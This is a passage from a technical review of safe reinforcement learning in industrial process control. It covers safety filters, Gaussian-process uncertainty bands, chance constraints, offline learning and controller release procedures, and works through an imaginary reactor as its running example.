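Here $\gamma_\Omega(x)$ is the smallest factor by which the set must be scaled to contain $x$. The researchers, who work at Bosch, tested the filter on a real electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the calculation never took longer than about 28 microseconds. Chemical reactors allow far more time for the calculation, so their designers are more likely to lack an accurate model than computing time.

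### Predictive filters and the backup plan

For a large nonlinear plant, computing the whole invariant set may be impractical. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this by planning an escape route each time the policy proposes an action. With $u_{\mathcal L}$ as the proposal, and assuming a perfect model for the moment, their filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_{\mathcal L}-u_0\rVert$$

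$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(k),\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S^t$$

The filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, respects all limits for $N$ steps, and ends in $S^t$, a region where a trusted controller can keep the plant safe from then on. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the action closest to the proposed one that can start such a plan.

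Suppose that on the imaginary reactor $S^t$ is the range from 78 to 82 °C, where an ordinary PID loop can take over. The temperature is 86 °C and the policy outputs 20%. The filter predicts that a minute at 20% would raise the temperature to 87.2 °C and that three minutes at 80% would then bring it back to 82 °C, so it allows the action. If the policy keeps outputting 20%, the filter also allows the second and third actions, which take the reactor to 89.3 °C. It raises the fourth to 27%, because 20% would push the temperature past the alarm limit. The barrier filter with $s=0.1$ would have changed the first action to 36%. The predictive filter leaves more room for exploration but relies more on its model.

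The filter sends only the first move of each plan to the valve and keeps the rest. If it can't find a full-length plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one, which is one step shorter. It can repeat this until the plant reaches $S^t$ and the trusted controller takes over.

With an imperfect model, the old plan might no longer work when the filter needs it. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits progressively along the plan. At step $i$ the plan has to leave a fraction $\epsilon_i$ of each limit unused:

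$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The constant $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can correct a departure from the plan. The plan must stay within conditions where the model is sufficiently certain. If the remaining model errors are small enough, the plant stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability.

The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, only 62% of each limit was available by the end of a 20-step plan. The controller learned the task in eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, and never broke a limit. The software updated the filter's model after every attempt, and the filter corrected fewer actions as the model improved. In a plant, the filter itself would therefore change through online learning, so a hazard study would need to cover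 its updates as well as the policy's.

### Recent process-control tests

Bloor and colleagues list barrier functions and control-invariant sets among the ways to achieve hard safety in process control, but most of the evidence comes from simulation. For example, *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a learned filter on simulated systems, including four connected water tanks.

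Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, describes in more detail how such a filter operates. A language model, rather than a reinforcement-learning policy, proposed new purity setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before accepting a proposal, the filter simulated the next 30 minutes from a copy of the column's state. If the simulation violated any of nine constraints, the filter kept the last accepted setpoints and recorded which constraint had failed and by how much. A hazard study team would want a similar log from a live plant.

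In 250 test runs the filter intervened 590 times, and 534 of those interventions happened because the required purity sat exactly on a safety limit. Rosenthal also had to add a small numerical tolerance, because rounding errors of about one part in a hundred million made a column that met its specification look unsafe. Engineers have to design the operating target and the filter's limit together. The filter limited the damage from a serious fault in which the language model stopped following the specification. At one operating point the worst accumulated error fell from 11.5 to 0.77. But the filter made its forecasts with an exact copy of the simulated column, and no such copy exists for a real plant.

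In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of a controller that learns in service. They trained a soft actor-critic policy in simulation and then continued training it on a real hydraulic test bench. The policy adjusted the tuning of an ordinary controller, and a filter made the smallest correction that should keep the error shrinking. Training on the hardware gave better force control than either the simulation-trained policy or fixed tuning, and the filter reduced chattering and instability. They still describe robustness under extreme conditions as a challenge. A bench-top cylinder pushing against a spring also differs greatly from a reactor in speed and in the harm an error could do.

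### How filters fail

A filter's guarantee depends on its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model can make their earlier filter fail, and add a recovery mechanism. It relaxes the limits so that the calculation always has an answer, then steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield loses its guarantee entirely if the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, such as a leak that drains it faster than 1 litre a second, because the game then counts as won.

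The filter also needs accurate data on the plant's current state. Bo and colleagues' Supervisor needs the reactant concentration, but many plants measure temperature continuously and concentration only through occasional samples. If the concentration is 0.9 moles per litre but the filter uses a value of 0.5, it may allow an action in a reactor that is seconds from its limit.

Measurement delay has a similar effect. With the imaginary reactor's valve at 20%, the temperature can rise by about 4 °C in three minutes. If the reading arrives three minutes late, a filter enforcing a 90 °C limit would have to act as if the limit were 86 °C. It could instead predict the present temperature from the commands it has already sent, but then it would rely even more on the model.

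Sometimes no permitted action passes the test. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, analyse how conflicts between safety limits and actuator limits can leave a barrier filter's quadratic program without a solution. A limit on how fast the valve can move can cause such a conflict. Suppose the reactor has reached 88 °C with the valve at 20%. The barrier filter with $s=0.1$ requires 38%, but a rate limit of 3 percentage points a minute allows only 23%. Even if the valve keeps opening as fast as the rate limit permits, the temperature peaks at nearly 91 °C. The filter should have acted earlier, and could have if its state had included the valve position as well as the temperature. Designers also need to specify what the software does when the solver finds no solution, because the valve won't move if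 the solver only returns an error.

Finally, the policy can learn to depend on the filter. If the filter changes every request for 20% to a safe 36%, training doesn't discourage the policy from choosing 20%. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the policy for corrected actions, but found that this doesn't guarantee it will learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the filter has to stay on after training.

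Adding a filter only after training the policy also has drawbacks. *FAITH* (2026), which trains robot controllers together with a learned filter, reports lower rewards and slightly less safety when the policy doesn't learn to work with the filter. On a plant, a switch that disables the filter should therefore also hand control to an ordinary PID loop. A rising count of corrections would be a useful warning, because the temperature chart can look normal while the filter is correcting an unsafe policy.

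A plant could also certify the policy as a whole. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) test a finished policy in simulation under noise, delay and drift, and leave a conventional controller in charge if the policy fails. But the certificate doesn't cover later updates to the policy.

### Why the trip stays

A good filter can still greatly reduce the number of demands on the safety instrumented system. In the earlier example, a filter that stopped nine in ten of the demands caused by exploration would cut the total from 2.1 a year to 0.3, which would return the system to low-demand service.

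The filter can't replace the trip, though, if it uses the same thermometer as the controller. Suppose that thermometer sticks at 80 °C and the policy outputs 20%. The filter predicts 81.5 °C a minute later and allows the move. Because the reading is still 80 °C at each later step, the filter allows every move for 22 minutes, while the real temperature climbs to 100 °C and the alarm doesn't sound.

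If such a fault occurred once in 20 years, a trip that fails on one demand in a hundred would let it cause a hazardous event once in 2,000 years. With only the filter, every such fault would cause a hazardous event, so there would be one every 20 years, and better mathematics in the filter would not change that rate.

A separate thermometer for the filter would deal with this fault. But the filter would still act through the same coolant valve, and if that valve jams at 20%, a correct command to open it has no effect. The trip has its own valves, and its rule is simple enough for a technician to test by feeding it a false reading of 100 °C.

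## Exploration confined by an estimate of uncertainty

A safety filter depends on its model, and a plant's model is usually least accurate in the conditions where a learning controller has most to learn. One response is to use a model that also estimates the error in each prediction. The controller then explores only where even a pessimistic prediction stays within limits. New measurements reduce the estimated error under similar conditions, so the permitted region grows.

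### A prediction with a band around it

The usual model for this is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Given some measurements $y$, it supplies a mean $\mu(x)$, which is the best guess at a point $x$, and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which gives the width of the uncertainty band there:

$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x$$

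The engineer chooses the kernel $k$, a formula for how closely the values at two points are related. $K$ contains its values for every pair of measured points, $k_x$ contains its values for $x$ and each measured point, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The readings $y$ appear only in the mean, so for a given kernel the width of the band depends on where the engineer has measured, not on the readings.

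A simple rule for the imaginary reactor is that each point of valve closure eventually adds 1 °C. A Gaussian process learns the departures from that rule. The engineer assumes that these departures have a standard deviation of 3 °C and are similar at valve positions within about 10 points of each other. One accurate measurement at 50% open agrees with the rule. The controller may try a valve position only if the predicted mean temperature plus two standard deviations stays below the 90 °C alarm.

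| Valve opening | Simple rule | Pessimistic temperature after measuring at 50% | After also measuring at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 °C | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C |
| 44% | 86 °C | 89.3 °C | 86.0 °C |
| 42% | 88 °C | 92.1 °C | 88.6 °C |
| 40% | 90 °C | 94.8 °C | 91.4 °C |

At first the controller may go down to 44%. If the temperature there also agrees with the rule, the controller may go to 42%. These limits depend on the kernel. If the engineer had assumed that only positions within about 5 points of each other behave alike, the pessimistic temperature at 44% would have been 91.2 °C, and the controller would not have been allowed to try that position.

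Robotics researchers developed this approach for tuning controllers. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) starts from settings known to be safe and tries new settings only if their entire uncertainty band lies within the safety limits.

### Chance constraints and backoffs

Because a band can be wrong, designers who rely on one usually specify a chance constraint, which caps the probability of ever leaving the permitted states $X$:

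$$\mathbb P\big(x_t\in X\ \text{for all } t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

A controller can't check this directly. Constraint tightening replaces it with a simpler test of whether the mean prediction stays a certain distance, called a backoff, inside each limit.

Two papers from 2021 show how this worked in process control. Savage, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model-free safe reinforcement learning for chemical processes using Gaussian processes*, simulated four-hour batches in a reactor with a limit of 420 K. Some of their Gaussian processes predicted future product, $Q$, and others predicted future limit violations, $G$. For each limit, the controller looked for the action that maximised

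$$\mathbb E[Q]+\beta\,\sigma[Q]-\omega\max\big(\mathbb E[G]+\sigma[G],\,0\big)$$

The controller favors actions whose effect on the product is uncertain but penalizes uncertainty about whether they would violate a limit. It found an effective policy in 100 batches, or about 16 days of reactor time. A backoff of one standard deviation leaves a 16% chance of exceeding the limit if the errors are normally distributed, and the penalty $\omega$ discourages violations without preventing them. Over the last 50 batches, the average temperature rose slightly above 420 K near the end. Savage and colleagues expected better tuning to correct this.

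Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, trained a policy offline on a Gaussian process model of an algae culture, built from 32 simulated batches. They allowed a 0.1% chance of breaking any of three limits. Since the chance of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, they gave each limit a third of the allowance, $\iota\approx1/3000$. The backoff is then

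$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\;\sigma$$

This formula is extremely cautious because it holds for any distribution of errors. It requires a margin of 55 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 if the errors followed a normal distribution. If predictions for the imaginary reactor had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the controller would have to keep the predicted mean below 63 °C to respect a 90 °C limit, even though the reactor normally runs at 80 °C.

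Mowbray and colleagues therefore scaled the backoffs down, using repeated simulations to find the best factors, much as *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) had tuned its own backoffs. The final policy broke no limit in 500 simulated batches. It scored about 8% less than schedules optimised without regard to uncertainty, but those broke a limit in more than 90% of runs. In a similar study, Pan and colleagues cut the probability of a violation from 82% to 1% and lost less than 2% of the product. However, once the backoffs are scaled down, the inequality's guarantee no longer holds, and the only evidence that the policy respects the limits comes from the simulations. Five hundred batches without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below 0.6%, which is six times the target.

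### A linear model with a learned correction

Both of those methods need a lot of data or simulation before the controller is any good. In May 2026, researchers at the engineering company ABB and at KTH in Stockholm proposed starting from something that most plants can supply, a linear model that is roughly right near the normal operating point. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, write the plant as

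$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+g(x)$$

where $x$ is the departure from normal, $A$ and $B$ are the known linear model, and $g$ is everything that the linear model misses. A Gaussian process learns $g$ while the plant runs. They also assume an ordinary linear controller, $u_{\text{lin}}(x)$, that would stabilise the plant if the linear model were exact.

To decide which actions are safe, they use a Lyapunov function, $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$, a single number for how far the plant is from normal. If $V$ keeps falling, the plant is on its way back. The true rate of change of $V$ is unknown because $g$ is unknown, so the method adds the worst contribution that the band allows:

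$$\underbrace{\nabla V^{\top}\big(Ax+Bu+\mu_t(x)\big)}_{\text{predicted change in } V}+\underbrace{\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\,\lVert\nabla V\rVert}_{\text{allowance for error}}+\lambda V(x)\ \le\ s$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast $V$ has to fall, and $\beta_t$ sets how many standard deviations the allowance covers. With $s=0$, the states where some permitted action meets the condition form a probabilistic version of a control-invariant set. At each step, a quadratic program picks the action:

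$$\min_{u,\;s\ge0}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{lin}}(x)\rVert^2+\rho\,s\quad\text{subject to the condition above and } u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

The slack variable $s$ allows violations of the safety condition, with a penalty $\rho$. Without $s$, the optimization problem would have no solution in some states.

In the imaginary reactor, suppose $V$ is the square of the temperature's distance from 80 °C and must fall by 5% a minute. At 86 °C with a perfect model, the valve has to be at least 47% open. If the true rate of heating could differ from the prediction by 0.3 °C a minute, the minimum rises to 53%. If it could differ by more than 1.65 °C a minute, even the fully open position of 80% is not enough, and the program can return an answer only by making $s$ positive.

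In the method of Tonini and colleagues, the exploration must come from the choice of targets. The method repeatedly picks a new operating point within the certified region, partly because the model is uncertain there, and steers the plant to it. Tonini and colleagues also describe the quadratic program as seeking information, but the term they add for this purpose uses the uncertainty at the current state, which is a constant at each step and so does not affect which action is best.

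### The three-tank test

The more realistic test simulated three connected water tanks, each with its own outlet valve, and a pump feeding the middle tank at a fluctuating rate. The water level in every tank had to stay between 45% and 87%. The model started with 200 samples from steady running, and the controller moved the valves once a second.

Without the safety layer, the level in the third tank dipped to 44.8% after about 131 seconds while moving toward a target of 45.2%. All levels stayed within their limits when the safety layer was used, over five rounds of exploration lasting about 2,000 seconds in total.

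The result is encouraging but small. The violation that the method prevented was 0.2 percentage points deep and occurred because the target was almost at the limit. Keeping targets one percentage point away from the limits would probably have prevented it too. The period without violations covers 33 minutes of simulated time, and Tonini and colleagues list hardware trials as a next step.

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested a related method on hardware, the thermal system of an electric vehicle on a test bench. Their controller changed only the setpoints and left the rest of the control to an ordinary feedback controller. It used a Gaussian process to choose the direction of each move and a barrier function to shorten moves near the safety limit. The system came within 2% of its best efficiency and stayed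 within the limit. Because the barrier function kept the system safe, a badly fitted uncertainty band in the Gaussian process would waste time without necessarily causing a violation.

### When the band is too narrow

In the method from ABB and KTH, safety does depend on the band. The theorem guarantees that if the program finds an action with $s=0$, the plant stays in the certified set with a chosen probability, provided that the true $g$ lies inside the band with at least that probability and the errors from sampling and state estimation have known bounds. When $s$ is positive, the guarantee doesn't apply, even though the software still produces valve positions that look normal. A plant would want to log $s$ and switch to a conventional controller whenever it rises above zero.

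Tonini and colleagues checked the bands on a simpler system with two variables, and most of their results fit the theorem poorly. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a very common choice that assumes smooth curves, bands meant to contain the truth 95% of the time contained it 34% of the time. Four variants and combinations of the RBF kernel did no better. The Matérn-5/2 kernel, which allows rougher curves, reached 74.5%, but the related Matérn-3/2 reached only 27%. A quadratic kernel reached 100%, but the unknown part of that system was itself quadratic, which an engineer wouldn't normally know in advance.

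With the RBF kernel, the typical error was about five times the model's predicted standard deviation. On the reactor at 86 °C, widening the 0.3 °C band by a factor of five would raise the minimum valve opening from 53% to 77%. That would leave almost no room to explore, because a poor model needs a wide band to reflect its actual errors.

The exploration runs had the same problem at the start. In the first three of twelve rounds, the bands covered 37% of the test points, and from the fourth round they covered all of them. By the end, the certified region had grown by 27.7%. No run broke a limit, but the theorem did not guarantee this in the first three rounds, because its main assumption was false. The worst-case allowances elsewhere in the method may have kept those runs within the limits.

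As a remedy, the paper proposes testing the bands on data held back from training and widening them until they cover 95% of those data. This helps, but a good average can hide poor coverage in one part of the plant. In the three-tank test, one fast version of the model had an overall coverage of 94.5%, but its coverage was 100% in the first and third tanks and 83.5% in the middle one, where the pump disturbs the level. Held-back data also come from states the plant has already visited, whereas the bands matter most at the edge of the explored region.

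Faster versions are needed because an exact Gaussian process slows down as data accumulate. With 200 data points, the exact model took 66.5 seconds, too slow even for a reactor that makes one decision a minute. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of points, and a week of one-minute readings has 50 times as many points. Sparse models, which summarise the data with 10 to 40 representative points, took about 0.03 seconds. But on the two-variable system, those with 20 to 40 representative points covered only 5% to 15% of the test data. Another way to limit computing time is to keep only some of the data, as Bloor, Savage and colleagues (2025) propose for batch processes in *A Subset Selection Strategy for Gaussian Process Q-Learning*.

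### A risk budget for a year

The theorem's probability applies to one step, and a plant takes a great many steps. To cover a longer period, the designer sets a total risk $\delta$ and divides it so that $\sum_k\delta_k\le\delta$. A reactor that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If its owners accept a 1% chance a year that the guarantee fails, each step gets

$$\delta_k=\frac{0.01}{525{,}600}\approx1.9\times10^{-8}$$

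or about 2 in 100 million. The first certificate for the three tanks used a risk level of 6%. If the method spent that much afresh at every one-second step, the total would pass 100% within 17 seconds.

On paper, a tiny risk per step is surprisingly cheap. The formula that Tonini and colleagues give for the width of the band is

$$\beta_t=\sigma_n\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta_t)\big)}+B$$

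where $\gamma_{t-1}$ measures how much the data so far could have revealed and $B$ limits how large and how irregular $g$ can be. Because the risk appears inside a logarithm, going from 5% to 2 in 100 million little more than doubles $\beta_t$ at most. No plant could check the result by counting, however. It would take about 300 years of independent one-minute readings without a single miss to confirm the figure with 95% confidence, and a test of 95% coverage reveals almost nothing about events this rare.

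The formula also needs a trustworthy value for $B$, a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they know about a plant. They add that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of the best-known family of safe tuning algorithms replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually $\beta=2$, and so lost its safety guarantee. In their longer study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), 2,862 of 10,000 simulated runs using that rule broke the safety limit. The ABB and KTH paper likewise reports a single value, $\beta=2.54$, for all twelve rounds of its two-variable test, whereas the formula makes $\beta$ grow with the data.

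*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates $B$ from data, with statistical guarantees, and tests the method on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to avoid $B$ by basing safety on a Lipschitz bound, which is a maximum slope. Suppose an engineer is sure that closing a valve by one percentage point never raises the reactor's eventual temperature by more than 2 °C. After an accurate reading of 80 °C at 50% open, the temperature is certain to stay at or below 90 °C at any opening down to 45%, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. If the temperature at 45% turns out to be 85 °C, the controller may close the valve further, to 42.5%.

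A process engineer can argue about a maximum slope in a review, which is a large advantage over $B$. The chosen maximum can still be wrong, because on a heat-releasing reactor a value measured near 80 °C may not hold at 89 °C.

### What safety costs a learner

Cautious exploration might be expected to slow learning down. A recent theorem suggests that, in the simplest case, it doesn't have to. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a plant with one state and one input,

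$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t$$

with unknown $a$ and $b$, random disturbances $w_t$ and a cost of $q x_t^2+r u_t^2$ at each step. They measure regret, the extra cost compared with the best controller of a certain type that knows $a$ and $b$ from the start. Their algorithm's regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. Earlier safe methods managed $T^{2/3}$. For a year of one-minute decisions these are about 725 and 6,500, before multiplying by constants that the theory leaves open. No algorithm can generally beat $\sqrt T$ even without safety constraints, so the constraints do not worsen the long-run rate.

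The reason is that the safety limits themselves produce information. An ordinary linear controller sets $u=-Kx$, so the input is always proportional to the state and only the combination $a-bK$ can be estimated from the data. Adaptive controllers have the same problem in steady running. When a limit forces the controller to depart from its usual rule, the input is no longer proportional to the state, and $a$ and $b$ can be estimated separately. If the limits are too loose to do this often, they also have little effect on control performance.

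For about the first $\sqrt T$ steps, the algorithm probes the system by adding small random changes to the actions of a controller already known to be safe. In a year-long run on the reactor, this takes about one 12-hour shift. The algorithm then estimates $a$ and $b$, and adjusts each action to be safe for every pair of values still consistent with the data.

For a plant engineer, the theorem shows only what is possible in principle. It requires a safe controller and a known range for $a$ and $b$ at the outset. It constrains the expected next state, so when that expected state is at the limit, a symmetrical disturbance would push the actual state past it half the time. If the disturbance has a known maximum, the designer can tighten the limits by that amount and get a hard guarantee. Parts of the proof also assume that the estimates of $a$ and $b$ are accurate to within $1/(\log T)^{46}$,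 which is less than $10^{-51}$ after a year of one-minute decisions. That figure may be an artefact of the proof, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a controller's first year.

Regret also excludes the loss from staying away from the safety limits, because the controller used for comparison obeys the same limits. It measures only the loss from not knowing the plant. The 8% that Mowbray and colleagues gave up came from staying away from the limits, and learning cannot recover all of it while the disturbances remain.

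Schiffer and Janson leave open whether $\sqrt T$ is achievable for all kinds of disturbance when the plant has more than one state. In such a plant, a controller may be unable to return to the safe region in one step. Even a simple stirred reactor has at least two states, its temperature and the concentration of its reactant.

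## Learning away from the plant and releasing fixed controllers

Engineers can avoid most of the difficulty of safe exploration by not letting the controller explore on the operating plant. They train a policy on a simulator or on stored data, test it, install it with its parameters frozen, and collect ordinary operating records while it runs. When they have trained a better policy, they test and install it the same way. Each reviewed version controls the plant until someone deliberately replaces it.

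The cycle of learning and release can be quick. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) describes a controller for 14 gates between the sea and a fjord on the Danish west coast. Whenever a new forecast arrives, the software learns a new strategy in a simulation of the water system and replaces the current strategy with it. The researchers call this online reinforcement learning, although every trial action happens in the simulation. The strategies change too often for each to have its own hazard study, so a review has to examine the simulator and the learning procedure instead.

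### Simulators and stored records

A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany. Its simulator matched measured electricity and gas use to within about 6% over two days. In 90 simulated days, the policy supplied heat for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the existing rule-based controller. In three days on the real network, the policy's heat cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.3 for the rule-based controller, and it fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 °C, against 1.1 °C. The advantage seen in simulation did not appear in the real trial, though the trial was short and the two controllers started from different conditions.

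Many plants have no simulator, and building one from records is hard. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, trained neural networks to imitate a water treatment plant in Alberta, Canada. The simulated sensor readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, less than two minutes of plant time. Models that joined recorded transitions together lasted much longer, partly because every state they produced came from the records.

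Offline reinforcement learning can do without the simulator. Park, Shim and Lee, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*, argue that it suits chemical plants because a single wrong exploratory action can cause serious damage. Its main difficulty is distribution shift, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes as the policy meeting situations that are poorly represented in the data. The trouble starts in the training target. For each stored step, Q-learning aims at

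$$\phi_t+\gamma\min_{u'}Q(x_{t+1},u')$$

and the minimum runs over all actions, including those nobody ever took. Suppose the imaginary reactor's records contain only valve positions between 45% and 60%. The network's estimate for 25% is a guess, and if the guess happens to be too low, the policy will choose 25%. A controller exploring on the plant would soon discover the error. An offline learner has no way to.

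Conservative Q-learning, which Park and colleagues used, makes actions outside the data look worse during training. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating them at all. In terms of rewards, it estimates the value $V$ of a state from recorded actions only, by minimising

$$\big|\tau-\mathbf 1(d<0)\big|\,d^2,\qquad d=Q(x,u)-V(x)$$

With $\tau=0.5$ this gives the average recorded outcome. With $\tau=0.9$, outcomes above $V$ count nine times as much as outcomes below it. If half the recorded actions in some state scored 0 and half scored 10, $V$ would be 9 instead of 5. The policy then imitates the recorded actions whose outcomes were above $V$.

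### Learning from 100 imperfect controllers

In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues from Imperial College London and Shell (2025) tested this on a simulated heat-releasing polymerisation reactor. The three tasks were starting the reactor up, switching to a second product grade, and switching back. Every 30 minutes the controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The reactor normally operates at 350 or 355 K, and the reaction runs away at roughly 365 K.

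For each task, the team generated data by running 100 PI controllers for 100 hours each, with settings drawn at random from a tenfold range. This gave about 20,000 records per task. The most cautious controllers never reached the target in that time, and aggressive settings risked a runaway. The team then trained two policies on these records, one by behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, and the other by implicit Q-learning.

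They then added a correction at the moment of use. A second network, $\hat c(x,u)$, predicts a cost, the combined error in temperature and polymer concentration. Its structure forces the prediction to be convex in the action, so for any given state the cost surface is a bowl with no false bottoms. (The weights on the action's path through the network cannot be negative, and the functions between layers must be convex and non-decreasing.) The controller moves each proposed action a step downhill before applying it:

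$$u\leftarrow u-\eta\,\nabla_u\hat c(x,u)$$

An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20 for the other network, but it gave worse corrections. The two networks often disagreed on whether to warm or cool the jacket. Accuracy on stored data appears to be a poor guide to how well a model will control the process.

In the scores below, 0 is the worst PI run for each task and 100 is the best.

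| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy and barely changed the strong one. During start-up, it slightly lowered the strong policy's average score but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, a trade-off most plants would accept.

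The comparison with conventional control is less impressive than it looks, because the best PI run scores 100 by definition. An engineer who picked the best of the 100 settings for each task would probably have beaten the average learned run. The correction reduces a predicted tracking error and doesn't check a temperature limit, as a safety filter might. The network that makes the prediction has no more information about unrecorded actions than the policy does.

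That gap matters, as a later study of start-ups on a similar simulated reactor found. *HOFLON* (2025) introduced a controller that learns from records how well each action tends to turn out, then picks the best-looking action at every step, with a penalty for unfamiliar ones. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, rebuilt it around a Gaussian process and chose the action that maximised

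$$\mu(x,u)-\kappa\,\sigma(x,u)$$

apart from a small penalty on abrupt moves. A controller that explores adds a bonus for uncertainty, and this one subtracts it. With $\kappa=0$, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. The controller turned the coolant up to its 400 K maximum, although no recorded run had gone above 344.4 K, and the reactor passed 550 K. With $\kappa=3$ none of the 15 failed and the temperature stayed below 356 K. The median run also scored higher than the best of the 100 recorded ones, which is a stronger result against conventional control than the earlier study's. But all 15 runs started from the same state on the same simulated plant, with different measurement noise and differently fitted models, and Chan and colleagues chose $\kappa$ using the same noise.

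### Learning fourteen numbers

A plant can also keep its existing controllers and let the learning algorithm choose their settings. Operators of batch reactors usually follow a recipe, such as "raise the feed at this rate, hold this temperature, and stop when the mass reaches this value", while PID controllers make the moment-to-moment adjustments. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) wrote a recipe with three phases and 14 adjustable numbers for a simulated polymerisation reactor. A neural network chooses each number at the point in the recipe where it is used, based on the state of the batch at that time.

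In 50 test batches, the recipe policies broke no constraint and finished more than an hour sooner, on average, than a manually tuned recipe. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly. Only 58 completed all 50 batches within five hours each, and the best of those broke a constraint in 1.54% of states and was slower than the manual recipe. Some of the recipe policies' advantage comes from the recipe's structure, which Brandner and Lucia modelled on the behaviour of an optimal controller with an exact model of the reactor. A plant without such a model might start from a worse recipe.

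Fourteen numbers are easier to review than a network because each has a name, a unit and a range that an engineer can justify. In the earlier rule for the imaginary reactor, $u=50+v\,(T-80)$, if the algorithm can choose $v$ only between 1.5 and 2.5, the valve will open to between 65% and 75% at 90 °C, whatever the training data contained. The recipe also fixes its numbers before each phase begins, so an operator can see them in advance and object.

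The review still takes a fair amount of work. Testing every combination of high and low values for 14 numbers takes $2^{14}=16{,}384$ simulated batches, and adding a middle value for each raises that to 4.8 million. The team can't just check each range separately, because a fast feed combined with a low temperature may let unreacted material build up dangerously, even if each is safe alone.

### Releasing a version

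Suppose engineers want to replace version 7 of the imaginary reactor's policy with version 8. The procedure and thresholds here are invented for illustration.

**Version record.** The engineers first record exactly what they are releasing: the weights, the training data and settings, the input scaling, the simulator version, the action limits, the safety filter, and the catalyst and equipment in place when the data were collected. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, converted each sensor reading at a water plant to a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values from a previous year. If someone updated those two values on a controller that scales its inputs this way, the same weights would produce different actions. The record also gives reviewers a specific version to approve where the rules require a management-of-change review.

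**Replay.** Next they feed version 8 the measurements from past upsets, including the yearly pump failure, and list every moment when it would have set the valve more than 5 points away from the recorded setting. Replay takes little effort and covers rare events, but it tests only one decision at a time. If the operator opened the valve to 65% and version 8 would have set it to 40%, the temperatures recorded afterward don't show what would have happened at 40%. Statistical methods can estimate a policy's performance from old data, though Bloor and colleagues note in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that process engineers have hardly explored them. These methods also work poorly when the old data contain no examples of what the new policy would do.

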